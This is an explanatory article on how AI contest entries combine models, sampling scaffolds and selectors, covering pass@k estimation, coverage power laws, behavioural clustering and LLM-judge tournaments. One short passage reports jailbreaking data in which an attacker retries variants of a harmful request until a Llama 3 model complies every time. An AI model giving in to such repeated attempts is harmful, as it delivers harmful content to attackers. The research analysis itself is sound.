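# Sampling, selection and scaffolds in AI contest results, and what the scores say about model capability

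## What do a model, a scaffold and a selector each do in a contest?

AI developers enter language models in programming and mathematics contests designed for people, and publish the results as a measure of the models' capability. The entrant is usually a model together with software that runs it many times and picks which answers to submit. In 2024 OpenAI entered o1-ioi, a version of its o1 model with extra training in programming, in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the yearly programming championship for school students. It scored 213 out of 600 points under the human contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem, and 362.14 on the same six problems with a limit of 10,000, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). A bronze medal that year required 216.97 points and a gold 359.71, by the IOI's statistics.

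### Why one model gives many answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every token it knows, a random draw using those probabilities picks one, and the model computes new probabilities with that token added to the text. Two runs on the same problem may produce the same text until one draw differs, after which the two answers can use different algorithms, or the same algorithm with and without a bug.

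A setting called temperature makes the draw more or less random. If the network gives token *i* the raw score z_i, the token's probability at temperature T is

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature T = 1. Lowering T to 0.5 changes the probabilities to 69% and 31%, and raising it to 2 changes them to 55% and 45%. As T approaches zero, the model picks the more likely token almost every time, so a contest entrant who sampled thousands of answers would get nearly identical ones. Some training methods also depend on variation between samples. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, drew 16 attempts at each training problem at temperature 1.0, and a problem could improve the model only if some attempts succeeded and others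 failed.

Results can differ greatly between runs of the same model on the same problem. OpenAI ran its o3 model 1,162 times on each problem from a set of contests on Codeforces, a website that hosts live programming competitions. On the opening problem of one contest, 1,156 runs produced a correct program. Only 57 did on a harder problem in the same contest, so someone who saw only one run would probably have concluded that o3 could not solve it. The success rate also did not follow difficulty for humans very closely. The model succeeded in 1,059 runs on a problem that Codeforces rates at 2700, which is hard, but in only 116 on one rated 1300.

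### One problem, from prompt to verdict

The model is the trained network, which produces one output each time it runs. A sample, or candidate, is one complete attempt at a problem from a single run. The scaffold is the software around the model that controls how often it runs, with which prompts and tools, and which output counts. The selector is the part of the scaffold that chooses which candidates to submit. The model, scaffold and computing budget together make up the system. The submission budget is the number of answers the contest allows per problem, regardless of how many candidates the system generates.

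o1-ioi's run at the 2024 olympiad shows the parts at work. An IOI problem comes in subtasks, versions of the problem with their own limits on the input, each worth some of the points. The scaffold made a separate document for every subtask, with the others cut out, and ran the model 10,000 times on each. (Elsewhere in the same paper OpenAI gives the figure as 10,000 per problem.) Within a single sample the model could already reason at length, write a C++ program, run it and repair it.

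The next step was to check the candidate programs. Because the official test cases are secret, the scaffold prompted the model to write small programs that generate random test inputs, and validators that check whether an input obeys the subtask's limits. It kept an input if at least 75% of the validators accepted it, and collected 256 inputs per subtask. These inputs came without correct outputs, so running the candidates on them could show which programs crashed and which agreed with one another, but could not prove that any of them was right.

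The selector then grouped programs with identical outputs, scored the groups, and took the best-scoring program from the best group. It submitted up to 50 programs per problem, rotating among the subtasks and starting with the hardest. The contest's grader returned a verdict on each submission, which the selector used to choose later submissions. Once a subtask was solved, the selector stopped submitting programs for it. If a harder subtask contained the solved one as a special case, the selector also discarded every candidate for the harder subtask whose outputs disagreed with those of the program that had just won full marks.

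In practice, the model and the scaffold are less separate than the definitions suggest. The scaffold called the model to write the tests as well as the answers. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes GenCluster, a system in which a language model also helps to select. It compares two candidate programs at a time and picks the better one, and programs that win more of these comparisons go to the grader earlier. A model can also do some of the scaffold's work within a single sample. OpenAI found that o3 often wrote a slow but simple program unprompted and compared its outputs with those of the fast program it planned to submit. For o3's attempt at the same 2024 problems, OpenAI replaced the grouping and scoring with a much simpler selector, which submitted the 50 samples, out of 1,024 per problem, that had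 used the most computing.

A score therefore measures the whole system, not only the model, even for the newest models. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special test setup to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles with no stated rules or goal.

### What each contest rewards

The IOI takes two days, with three problems and five hours each day. Every problem is worth 100 points. A program's score on a subtask is its lowest score on any test case in that subtask, and the contestant keeps the best result on each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the IOI's 2026 rules, one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, and another earns 0 and 40. The contestant gets 70 for the problem, although each program alone would earn only 40. Contestants see their score on every subtask after each submission.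 They may submit 50 times per problem, at most once a minute until the last 15 minutes, and the *Contest Rules* for 2025 set the same limits.

Under these rules, a wrong submission uses up one of 50 slots but carries no other penalty. Submitting 50 copies of a program, or 50 different programs that share a mistake, scores the same as submitting one of them. A good list of submissions is therefore varied, even if that means including candidates that look weaker individually. Ficek and colleagues built their selector on this principle. In each round, it repeatedly picks the candidate least similar to those already picked, up to ten, then groups the rest of the pool around them and submits the most promising program from each group.

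IOI medals depend on rank. Ficek and colleagues summarise the rule as gold for roughly the top twelfth of contestants, silver for the next sixth and bronze for the next quarter, so the thresholds move with the difficulty of the problems and the strength of the field. Gold required 359.71 points in 2024 and 438.30 in 2025. The IOI's silver threshold in 2025 was 338.01, so a score of 400 would have won gold in 2024 but silver in 2025.

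The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams of three, who share one computer for five hours at its World Finals. It gives no partial credit. The ICPC's rules for the 2026 finals rank teams by the number of problems solved and break ties by total time. For each problem a team solves, its total time includes the minutes from the start of the contest to the accepted solution, plus 20 for every earlier rejected attempt. Rejected attempts at a problem the team never solves add no time, and neither do programs that fail to compile, according to the ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025).

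Those 20 minutes matter more in a close race. On the ICPC (2025) scoreboard, the winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 problems with 21 submissions. Their ten rejections accounted for 200 of their 1,478 penalty minutes. The University of Tokyo had only one rejection and 1,116 minutes, but came second because it solved ten problems. Tsinghua and Peking universities each solved nine, with 865 and 887 minutes according to the results archive CPHOF. Only the top four teams received gold, and Tsinghua took fourth place by 22 minutes. It would have lost the gold medal if it had made two more wrong submissions on problems it went on to solve.

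For an AI system with a thousand candidate programs, the ICPC penalises guessing only mildly if the claim is that the system solved ten problems, and more heavily if the claim is about its place in the ranking. In both cases, variety among the candidates helps less than at the IOI, because two programs that each pass half of the test cases earn no credit at the ICPC.

Codeforces penalizes guessing more directly. Under the default rules posted by its founder, Mike Mirzayanov, a problem loses value every minute, and each earlier submission on it takes off another 50 points. On a problem that starts at 500 points, one failed attempt loses as many points as 25 minutes of delay. During the contest, participants see results only on a small set of tests called pretests. The full tests run afterwards, on the last submission that passed the pretests, so a contestant who replaces a correct program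 with a wrong one that also passes the pretests gets no points for the problem.

The site turns results into a rating similar to the Elo rating in chess. In the usual Elo formula, a competitor rated R_A finishes ahead of one rated R_B with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), so a lead of 400 points means finishing ahead about ten times in eleven. AI developers often estimate a model's rating by simulating past contests. For o3, OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem against the full tests and counted the problem as solved if any of them passed, whereas people competing live see only the pretests. OpenAI considered the difference small because pretests in the top division are usually thorough and o3 seldom failed many times before succeeding. It also gave o3 the median points of the people who had solved the same problem with the same number of failures, to avoid rewarding the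 model for working on every problem at once.

Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) write proofs for six problems, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day and no computers or calculators. Under the IMO's *Regulations* (2025), the leaders of a contestant's national team and a separate group of coordinators each assess the work against an approved marking scheme, then agree on a whole number of points from 0 to 7 for each problem. The maximum total is 42. Partial progress can earn some points, but only a complete and correct argument earns full marks. Grading begins after the work is handed in, so a system that generates a thousand proofs of one problem and can submit only one has to find a good one without help from the graders.

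### Three ways to use more computing

Test-time compute is the computing a system uses while answering, rather than during training. A system can use it to generate many separate samples, to reason for longer within one sample, or to revise earlier answers using feedback. These methods have different strengths, and most contest systems combine them.

Parallel samples can run at the same time, so with enough chips a large pool takes little longer than its slowest sample, which matters in a five-hour contest. OpenAI says that on a very large cluster, picking o3's top-ranked solutions takes barely longer than the longest single run. But no sample can use what another has found, and a person or program must sort through the pool at the end.

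Longer reasoning happens in sequence, so the model can notice an error, abandon an approach, or test a program and fix it, as o3 did with its slow reference programs. All of that counts as one sample, so even a "single-sample" score may include a good deal of trial and error. There is a limit to how long a model can reason. Samadi and colleagues let the models they tested run to their limits, which were between 64,000 and 120,000 tokens.

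At the IOI, a model can use the grader's scores to revise its programs. Ficek and colleagues tested single samples, parallel sampling and revision on the IOI 2025 problems, using the same small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, for all three. One sample per problem averaged 291 points. Taking the best result on each subtask from 200 parallel samples, with no submission limit, raised the score to 461. Their revision method, GenCorrect, runs five rounds, each with up to 200 candidates and ten submissions, and shows the model its earlier programs and their subtask scores before each new round. It reached 468, above the gold threshold and within the 50-submission limit. The first round alone averaged 360.6. The later gain of more than 100 points reflects both feedback and four more batches of candidates, so it overstates the effect of feedback alone.

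On the 12 ICPC 2025 problems, the same procedure raised the number the model solved only from 8.6 to 9.4, and progress began to level off after the third round. Ficek and colleagues suggest that a pass or fail result gives the model less information than the IOI's subtask scores. At the mathematical olympiad, marks come only after the contest, so a system can revise its proofs using only its own criticism.

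## How much does repeated sampling raise the chance of a correct answer?

On the harder Codeforces problem that o3 solved in 57 of 1,162 runs, a single run succeeds about 5% of the time. Fifty runs would include at least one correct program about 92% of the time. To see why, suppose each sample is correct with probability p. It is wrong with probability 1 − p, so k independent samples are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one is correct is

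1 − (1 − p)^k

Repeated sampling raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer only if p, the chance that a single sample is correct, is above zero. At p = 1%, 50 independent samples give a 39.5% chance and 500 give 99.3%. Reaching a 50% chance takes roughly 0.7/p samples, which is 69 at p = 1% and about 6,900 at p = 0.01%.

Averaging this chance over a set of problems gives coverage, or pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Coverage is also the score a system would get with oracle selection, which always picks a correct candidate if there is one, so a real selector can match it but not beat it. For contests that give partial credit, the counterpart is Score@k, which adds up the best score on each subtask among k samples. Nemotron-3-Nano-CC's 461 points on the IOI 2025 problems were its Score@200.

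### Estimating coverage from a limited number of samples

The simplest way to measure pass@k is to draw k samples per problem and count the problems with a success, but the result is noisy. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found a better use for the same samples. They drew N samples per problem, counted the c correct ones, and calculated

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

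where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct one. Suppose 2 of 10 samples are correct and k is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three, of which 56 are entirely wrong, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 53.3%.

Putting the measured success rate into the earlier formula instead gives estimates that are too low on average. Here, the measured rate of 20% gives 48.8%. Suppose a problem has p = 50%, so pass@2 is 75%, and we estimate pass@2 from two samples. Both samples fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. The earlier formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in these cases, which averages to 62.5% when weighted by how often each case occurs. The formula with combinations gives 0%, 100% and 100%, and the same weighting gives the correct 75%.

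Chen and colleagues used their estimator on Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, with 200 samples for each of 164 short Python problems. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample and 70.2% with 100.

### Equal averages, different curves

If Codex had had a 28.8% chance of solving each problem, 100 samples per problem would have solved practically all of them. Instead, 30% remained unsolved because its chance of success varied from nearly certain on some problems to almost zero on others.

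Repeated sampling can help very different amounts on two benchmarks where a model has the same pass@1. For example, a model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem per attempt on one benchmark, while on another it always solves 1% of the problems and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is 1% on both. With 500 samples per problem, coverage reaches 99.3% on the first benchmark and stays at 1% on the second.

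Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that coverage never exceeds the curve calculated from the average success rate per sample, p, and matches it only if all problems are equally hard for the model. Extra samples add nothing on an easy problem once one has succeeded, and they barely help on a very hard one.

### Up to 10,000 samples per problem

The best-known measurements come from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which used five tasks: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs that a computer checks (MiniF2F), programming contest problems (CodeContests) and reported issues in open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). Two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each made 10,000 independent attempts at every mathematics, proof and contest problem. For the software issues, the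 researchers gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct tools for searching and editing code. Each of these attempts was a whole working session, so they stopped at 250 per issue to save money.

Coverage rose on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it rose from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 56% counts an issue as solved if any of the 250 patches passed the tests. On MATH, the smaller Llama model's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000, but the methods Brown and colleagues tried for picking out the correct answer improved almost not at all over that range. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests.

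They found that many of the curves roughly follow

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

where c is coverage and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. Both constants are negative, so ak^b shrinks towards zero as k grows and coverage approaches 100%. A curve drawn through the two SWE-bench results has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It gives 27% coverage at five samples, close to the 29.6% that Brown and colleagues measured. The law fits some cases badly, including the smaller Llama model on formal proofs.

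Many of these curves are close to straight lines over a wide range when each step along the horizontal axis multiplies the number of samples by ten. Equal gains in coverage therefore require exponentially more samples. DeepSeek's attempts cost 0.72 cents each, so one attempt at all 300 issues cost about $2. Five attempts per issue cost $10.80 and raised coverage by almost 14 points. At the same price per attempt, 250 attempts per issue would cost about $540 and add another 26 points.

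Repeated sampling with a cheap model can still be good value. One attempt per issue with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24% of the issues, less than DeepSeek solved with five attempts per issue. But taking many samples from a small model is not always better than taking fewer from a large one. For the same amount of computing, the smaller Llama model had higher coverage than the larger one on both sets of word problems and on formal proofs, while the larger was almost always better on programming contests.

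### How exponential gains average out to a power law

On any one problem, each extra sample multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, 1 − p, where p is the chance that a single sample is correct, so failure falls exponentially. Averaged over a whole benchmark, failure falls much more slowly and roughly follows a power law, shrinking by a constant factor each time the number of samples doubles. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from Brown and colleagues and found both patterns.

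This happens because p varies from problem to problem. For example, a benchmark might have four problems with success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The table shows the chance of solving each one.

| Samples | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.1% | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 18.9% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.4% | 9.5% | 1.0% | 43.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 9.5% | 68.2% |
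| 10,000 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.2% | 90.8% |

The chance of solving each problem rises from near zero to near certainty over a fairly narrow range of sample counts, but that range differs from problem to problem. Each tenfold increase in samples makes one more problem likely to be solved, which raises coverage by about 25 percentage points.

Across many problems, the average chance that all k samples fail is the integral of (1 − p)^k over the distribution of p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the integral is 1/(k + 1), so 9 samples leave 10% of problems unsolved and 99 samples leave 1%. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of problems near p = 0 is close to Cp^(b−1), with C and b positive, the share left unsolved approaches CΓ(b)k^(−b) as k grows, where Γ is the gamma function. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law only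 if the density has this form near p = 0. A smaller b means more problems with a tiny p and slower progress. Bay and Yearick calculate that halving the failures takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, which is about ten times as many when b is 0.3.

Without such a tail, the failure rate falls faster. Schaeffer and colleagues found an example in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps trying variations of a harmful request until a model complies. One version of Llama 3 complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, and the attacker's failure rate fell faster than any power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) extends the proof to this case, showing that if problems become rare enough as p approaches zero, the failure rate eventually falls faster than any power law in k.

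Coverage can also level off below 100%, because problems with p = 0 stay unsolved at any budget. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that, in the data from Brown and colleagues, the larger Llama model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of 140 CodeContests problems. Some of those problems may be very hard for it rather than impossible, since a model with p = 0.01% would fail all 10,000 attempts more than a third of the time.

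This uncertainty makes it risky to predict coverage at large budgets from a small test. One sample per problem could never distinguish the two imaginary benchmarks with a pass@1 of 1%, however many problems they contained. Singh and Singh prove more generally that n samples per problem determine coverage up to k = n, but that beyond this point the prediction usually depends on assumptions about how p is distributed. They asked what 16 samples per problem would show about failure at k = 1,000 if there were unlimited problems of the same kind. Across four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest failure rate consistent with the results ranged from 1.5 to more than 2,600 times the lowest. With 64 samples, the range on MATH narrowed to about 3%.

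The usual way to forecast pass@k is to extend a fitted line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and spend more of the samples on the hardest problems. Their forecasts followed the measured curves much more closely than those of earlier methods. But when Singh and Singh fitted a beta distribution to 16 and 64 samples per problem, it underestimated the remaining failures on GSM8K by a factor of at least 85. Nearly all of those failures came from a single problem, which the larger Llama model had solved 13 times in 10,000 attempts.

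### Samples that repeat the same mistake

Correlation between samples does little to reduce the benefit of repeated sampling on a single problem, though researchers often say it does. Bay and Yearick ran a small Llama model on 500 MATH problems, with five separate sessions of 256 samples for each problem. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions beyond what chance would produce, with a correlation of 0.0007. Across the whole benchmark the correlation was 0.40, almost entirely because some problems were harder than others. So the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance that one sample is correct and k is the number of samples, holds up well for one problem at fixed settings. A lack of variety lowers the chance of a correct answer by making p small.

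Suppose one strategy solves a problem 10% of the time, another never solves it, and a model chooses the second in 95% of its samples. Its p is then 0.5%, and 20 samples give a 9.5% chance of success. Giving each strategy ten samples raises the chance to 65%. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) trained models to solve arithmetic puzzles with two search methods. On many puzzles the models used one method almost every time, even when the training examples were evenly divided between the two. Training a separate model for each method and splitting the samples between the models raised coverage at 1,024 samples by up to 8 points, and by up to 20 points on puzzles chosen to suit only one method. In a mathematical reasoning test with a 7-billion-parameter model, their approach needed 256 samples to match ordinary training at 1,024.

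Raising the temperature is a simpler way to get variety, but it makes the typical sample somewhat worse. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for one sample and 0.8 for 100.

Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tested many more samples on Qwen3, a newer family of open models. On AIME 2025, an American mathematics contest with 30 problems, a model with 4 billion parameters solved no new problems between 1,024 and 13,312 samples at one temperature, once they had discarded lucky guesses. It solved two more when the samples were spread over many temperatures. The researchers conclude that some problems are solvable only at certain temperatures, but part of the difference may be luck. On one problem, the model succeeded twice in 1,024 samples at temperature 0.7 and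 never at 0.9. If its success rate had been 0.2% at both temperatures, there would still have been about a one in eight chance that all 1,024 samples at 0.9 failed.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports that samples increasingly repeat the same lines of reasoning as more are drawn, and recommends spending some of the computing on revising answers. *Planned Test-Time Scaling with Coordinated Reasoning Paths* (2026) instead has a model follow several deliberately different outlines. Compared with ordinary repeated sampling, this raised coverage at 64 samples by up to 13.4 points for models with 1.7 billion parameters and up to 6.7 points for models with 4 billion.

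The training that improves a reasoning model's single answers can also reduce the variety of its answers. In this training, called reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them at some point in the tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 samples. Training had made the models more likely to solve problems they could already sometimes solve, but they could no longer solve some others. The model with the best single-sample score may therefore not be the best choice for a contest system that draws thousands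 of samples.

Other experiments suggest that the reversal does not always happen. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe drew 128 samples each from a Qwen3 model and a version with extra reinforcement learning on AIME 2025, with long reasoning switched on. The gap narrowed, but the original model never caught up when all its samples used the same temperature. *INFUSER* (2026), which describes a way for a model to improve using its own training problems, reports that the trained model had higher coverage than the original at up to 128 samples on four mathematics benchmarks. On a test of general reasoning, the original model overtook the trained one at four samples.

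### Correct answers from wrong reasoning

In experiments by Brown and colleagues, Pythia-160M, a language model with only 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of the MATH problems with one sample per problem. With 10,000 samples per problem, its coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, was 57%. The grading program checked only the final answer, so a sample counted as correct even if its reasoning was nonsense.

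Many mathematics problems have short answers that a model can guess by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would find the answer to 63% of problems within 1,000 attempts and to nearly all within 10,000. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters reached 100% coverage with 8,192 samples on a set of probability questions that had only 30 different answers. Random guessing among those 30 answers would reach 97% with 100 samples. *INFUSER* leaves pure multiple-choice tests out of its coverage curves for the same reason.

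Programs are much harder to guess than MATH answers, since they must give the right output on many hidden tests. Every Pythia model that Brown and colleagues tried scored zero on CodeContests, even with 10,000 samples. The difficulty of guessing may explain some of the contrast with MATH, but they also suspect that Pythia had seen too little code in training.

Checks of the written reasoning suggest that guessing is a small problem for stronger models on easier questions and a larger one when the number of samples is very large. Brown and colleagues read 105 GSM8K solutions in which the smaller Llama model reached the correct answer, and found valid reasoning in more than 90%. Yue and colleagues examined 25 GSM8K problems that an original model solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. But when Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe increased the number of samples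 on AIME from 1,024 to 13,312, GPT-5 classified the reasoning behind every newly "solved" problem as invalid. None of these checks covered Pythia-160M, so it is unknown how much of its 57% came from valid reasoning.

A wrong answer key can raise coverage. One GSM8K problem about bets on horse races has an error in its official solution. The larger Llama model never gave the official answer in 10,000 attempts, while the smaller one sometimes did and was marked correct.

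Dragoi and colleagues propose a stricter measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves in at least a fraction τ of its samples. On a harder set of the probability questions, an original model had higher coverage at large k than the versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. Its coverage dropped sharply when they counted only problems it solved in at least 2.5% of samples, which suggests that much of its lead came from guessing. But guessing cannot fully explain the reversals that Yue and colleagues found, because the same pattern appeared on programming problems.

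## How does a system choose what to submit from thousands of candidates?

A correct program in a pool of 5,000 scores only if the system submits it, and the system must choose its few submissions without seeing the official tests. Selectors for programming contests usually discard programs that are certainly wrong, then group the rest by behaviour, rank the groups, and decide which programs to submit first.

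A small invented problem can illustrate each stage. The input is a non-empty list of whole numbers, and the program must print the largest total of any block of one or more neighbouring numbers. In the problem statement's only example, the list is 4, −1, 3 and the answer is 6. Lists of up to 100 numbers form a subtask worth 30 points, and lists of up to 200,000 numbers form another worth 70. A model has written ten programs, A to J.

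| Programs | Method | Output for 4, −1, 3 | Output for −2, 5, 1 | Output for −3, −1, −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Correct and fast | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| B | Correct but slow | 6 | 6 | −1 |
| C, D, E | Allow an empty block | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| F, G | Add up the whole list | 6 | 4 | −6 |
| H | Only tries blocks that begin at the first number | 6 | 4 | −3 |
| I | Adds up the positive numbers | 7 | 6 | 0 |
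| J | Prints the largest number | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A earns all 100 points. B tries every possible block, which takes too long on the longer lists, so it earns only 30. The others earn nothing.

### Filtering on the published examples

The check that takes the least compute is to run every program on the example in the problem statement. Program I prints 7 and program J prints 4, so the selector discards both. The other six wrong programs happen to print the expected output, 6, so the selector keeps them.

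AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for Codeforces problems, drew up to a million samples per problem and submitted at most ten (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*). Filtering on the example tests eliminated about 99% of the samples. On roughly one problem in ten, no sample passed.

Suppose one sample in 10,000 is correct and 0.73% of samples pass the examples, the average for AlphaCode's largest model (41 billion parameters). Every correct program passes, so about 1.4% of the programs that pass are correct. Filtering out the programs that fail therefore raises the chance that ten random picks include a correct one from 0.1% to about 13%.

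Drawing more samples doesn't help without the filter, because ten random picks from a million samples are no more likely to include a correct program than ten from a thousand. With the filter, the largest model solved 15.6% of the test problems using 1,000 samples per problem and 27.7% using 100,000.

The filter becomes less useful as the pool grows. At a pass rate of 0.73%, 1,000 samples leave about seven programs, and the system can submit them all, but a million samples leave about 7,300, and the system has to pick ten to submit at random. More samples then help only on problems where very few programs pass.

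### Grouping programs by what they do

Submitting both C and D would waste a slot, since they make the same mistake. To detect such duplicates, the selector can run the programs on test inputs that a model writes and group those that give the same outputs, as o1-ioi's selector did. Researchers call this behavioural clustering, and each group a cluster.

On the lists −2, 5, 1 and −3, −1, −2, the eight survivors form four clusters: A and B; C, D and E; F and G; and H alone. Only the second list, which is all negative, separates the correct programs, A and B, from C, D and E. If the model had not generated such a list, all five would have been in one cluster, and the selector might have submitted C to represent them.

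Generated inputs can also break the rules of the problem. A model might produce an empty list, which this problem does not allow. If program A crashes on it while program B prints 0, the two correct programs would end up in different clusters. GenCluster reduces this risk with validators and the same 75% rule as o1-ioi. AlphaCode had no validators. Its developers trained a separate model to write test inputs and used 50 per problem, reasoning that even invalid inputs can help group programs.

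The table shows the share of test problems that AlphaCode's largest model solved with ten submissions, according to Li and colleagues.

| Samples per problem | Filtering only | Filtering and clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.6% | 16.4% |
| 10,000 | 23.2% | 25.4% |
| 100,000 | 27.7% | 29.6% |

The gain at 100,000 samples is only about three of the 165 test problems. Clustering matters more when many candidates remain. On a separate set of 117 problems, it made almost no difference for a one-billion-parameter model with 1,000 samples (12.2% solved with clustering, 12.4% without). With a million samples, it raised the solve rate from 24.2% to 28.4%.

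Samadi and colleagues found that as GenCluster used more test inputs, its clusters became purer, meaning that good and bad programs were less often mixed together. But the clusters also became smaller, which left more of them to rank. An alternative to adding inputs is to choose them more carefully. The method in *S* (2025) creates inputs adaptively to improve the choice between candidates. *CodeMonkeys* (2025) describes a system for fixing reported software issues in which the model writes a test along with each proposed fix.

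Clustering also works poorly when a problem has several valid answers, because two correct programs may print different ones. By Li and colleagues' rough count, about a quarter of their validation problems have more than one valid answer.

### Ranking by cluster size or by a learned score

AlphaCode submitted one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. Li and colleagues found that this order worked best, and suggested this was because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can be wrong in many ways.

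In the invented set, the largest cluster is wrong because its three programs, C, D and E, all make the natural mistake of allowing an empty block. A system with one submission would choose one of them and score zero. With three submissions, it would be certain to try A or B, whose cluster is tied for second largest with the cluster of F and G.

A selector can also use a learned score, which is a trained model's estimate of how likely a program is to be correct. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a system that combines cluster size with such a score. The system drew up to a million samples per problem from several versions of the language model Gemini Pro that Google had trained further on contest programs. It discarded programs that failed to compile or failed the problem's example tests, which removed about 95% of the samples and left 50,000 on average. It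 then kept the ten largest clusters, used a scoring model also based on Gemini Pro to give each program in them a score between 0 and 1, and submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster.

In the invented set, A and B share a cluster because clustering on short lists could not distinguish them. A scoring model might score A at 0.9 and B at 0.6. The selector would then submit A for that cluster and earn 100 points instead of 30.

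AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million. Clustering and scoring can explain very little of that reduction, because if 95% of 100 samples fail the filter, about five remain, and a system allowed ten submissions can usually submit them all. The reduction must come mostly from the model writing correct programs much more often. At a million samples, the same failure rate would leave 50,000 programs for ten submissions, so the selector matters a great deal. However, AlphaCode 2 changed the model, the training data and the selector together, so the increase from 25% to 43% does not show how much each contributed.

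### Letting a model compare programs

Models can also compare candidates without special training for the task. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of having a model judge choose among ten answers. In the first, the judge gave each answer a whole-number rating from 1 to 5, which often produced ties. In the second, it compared every pair of answers, and the answer with the most wins ranked first.

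Comparing every pair of N answers takes N(N − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 45 for ten answers but 499,500 for 1,000. GenCluster therefore compares only one representative from each cluster, and compares each representative with ten others chosen at random. A thousand clusters would then need at most 10,000 comparisons.

Samadi and colleagues at NVIDIA ran GenCluster on IOI 2025 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download. The six problems had 39 subtasks. For each subtask, the model wrote 5,000 programs (195,000 in total), 100 input generators and 100 validators. GenCluster clustered the programs using 100 accepted inputs per subtask, then removed clusters whose programs printed no output for any of the inputs, for example because they crashed.

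GenCluster chose the program with the longest reasoning to represent each cluster. In every comparison, a language model received the problem and two programs, reasoned about both, scored each from 0 to 10 and picked the better one. Because such judges can favour a program for its position in the prompt, each program came first in about half of its comparisons. GenCluster then ranked the clusters by number of wins, which worked slightly better than ranking them by average score.

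In the invented set, A, C, F and H might represent the four clusters. The judge could probably see that F and H are wrong, since adding up the whole list is an obvious error. Comparing A and C is harder, because the judge has to notice what C prints when every number is negative. If it misses that, it may rank C first.

Comparing each cluster several times reduces the effect of any single mistake by the judge. If the judge picks a correct program over a wrong one 80% of the time, and chooses at random between two wrong ones, a correct program facing ten wrong opponents has a 68% chance of winning at least eight times. A wrong program facing ten other wrong ones has a 5.5% chance. Among 1,000 wrong clusters, about 55 would reach eight wins, compared with about 500 that would win if each had only a single comparison.

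Samadi and colleagues found that the contest score largely stopped improving after ten comparisons per cluster, and they suggest that this may reflect the limits of using a model as a judge. The judge probably repeats its mistakes. If it misses the case of all-negative lists in one comparison, it will probably miss it in the next. If its mistakes were independent, 100 comparisons per cluster would separate correct programs from wrong ones almost perfectly.

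The tournament's comparisons took about 7.3 billion tokens, roughly as many as generating the 195,000 programs, which took about 37,000 tokens each.

### Spreading submissions over subtasks

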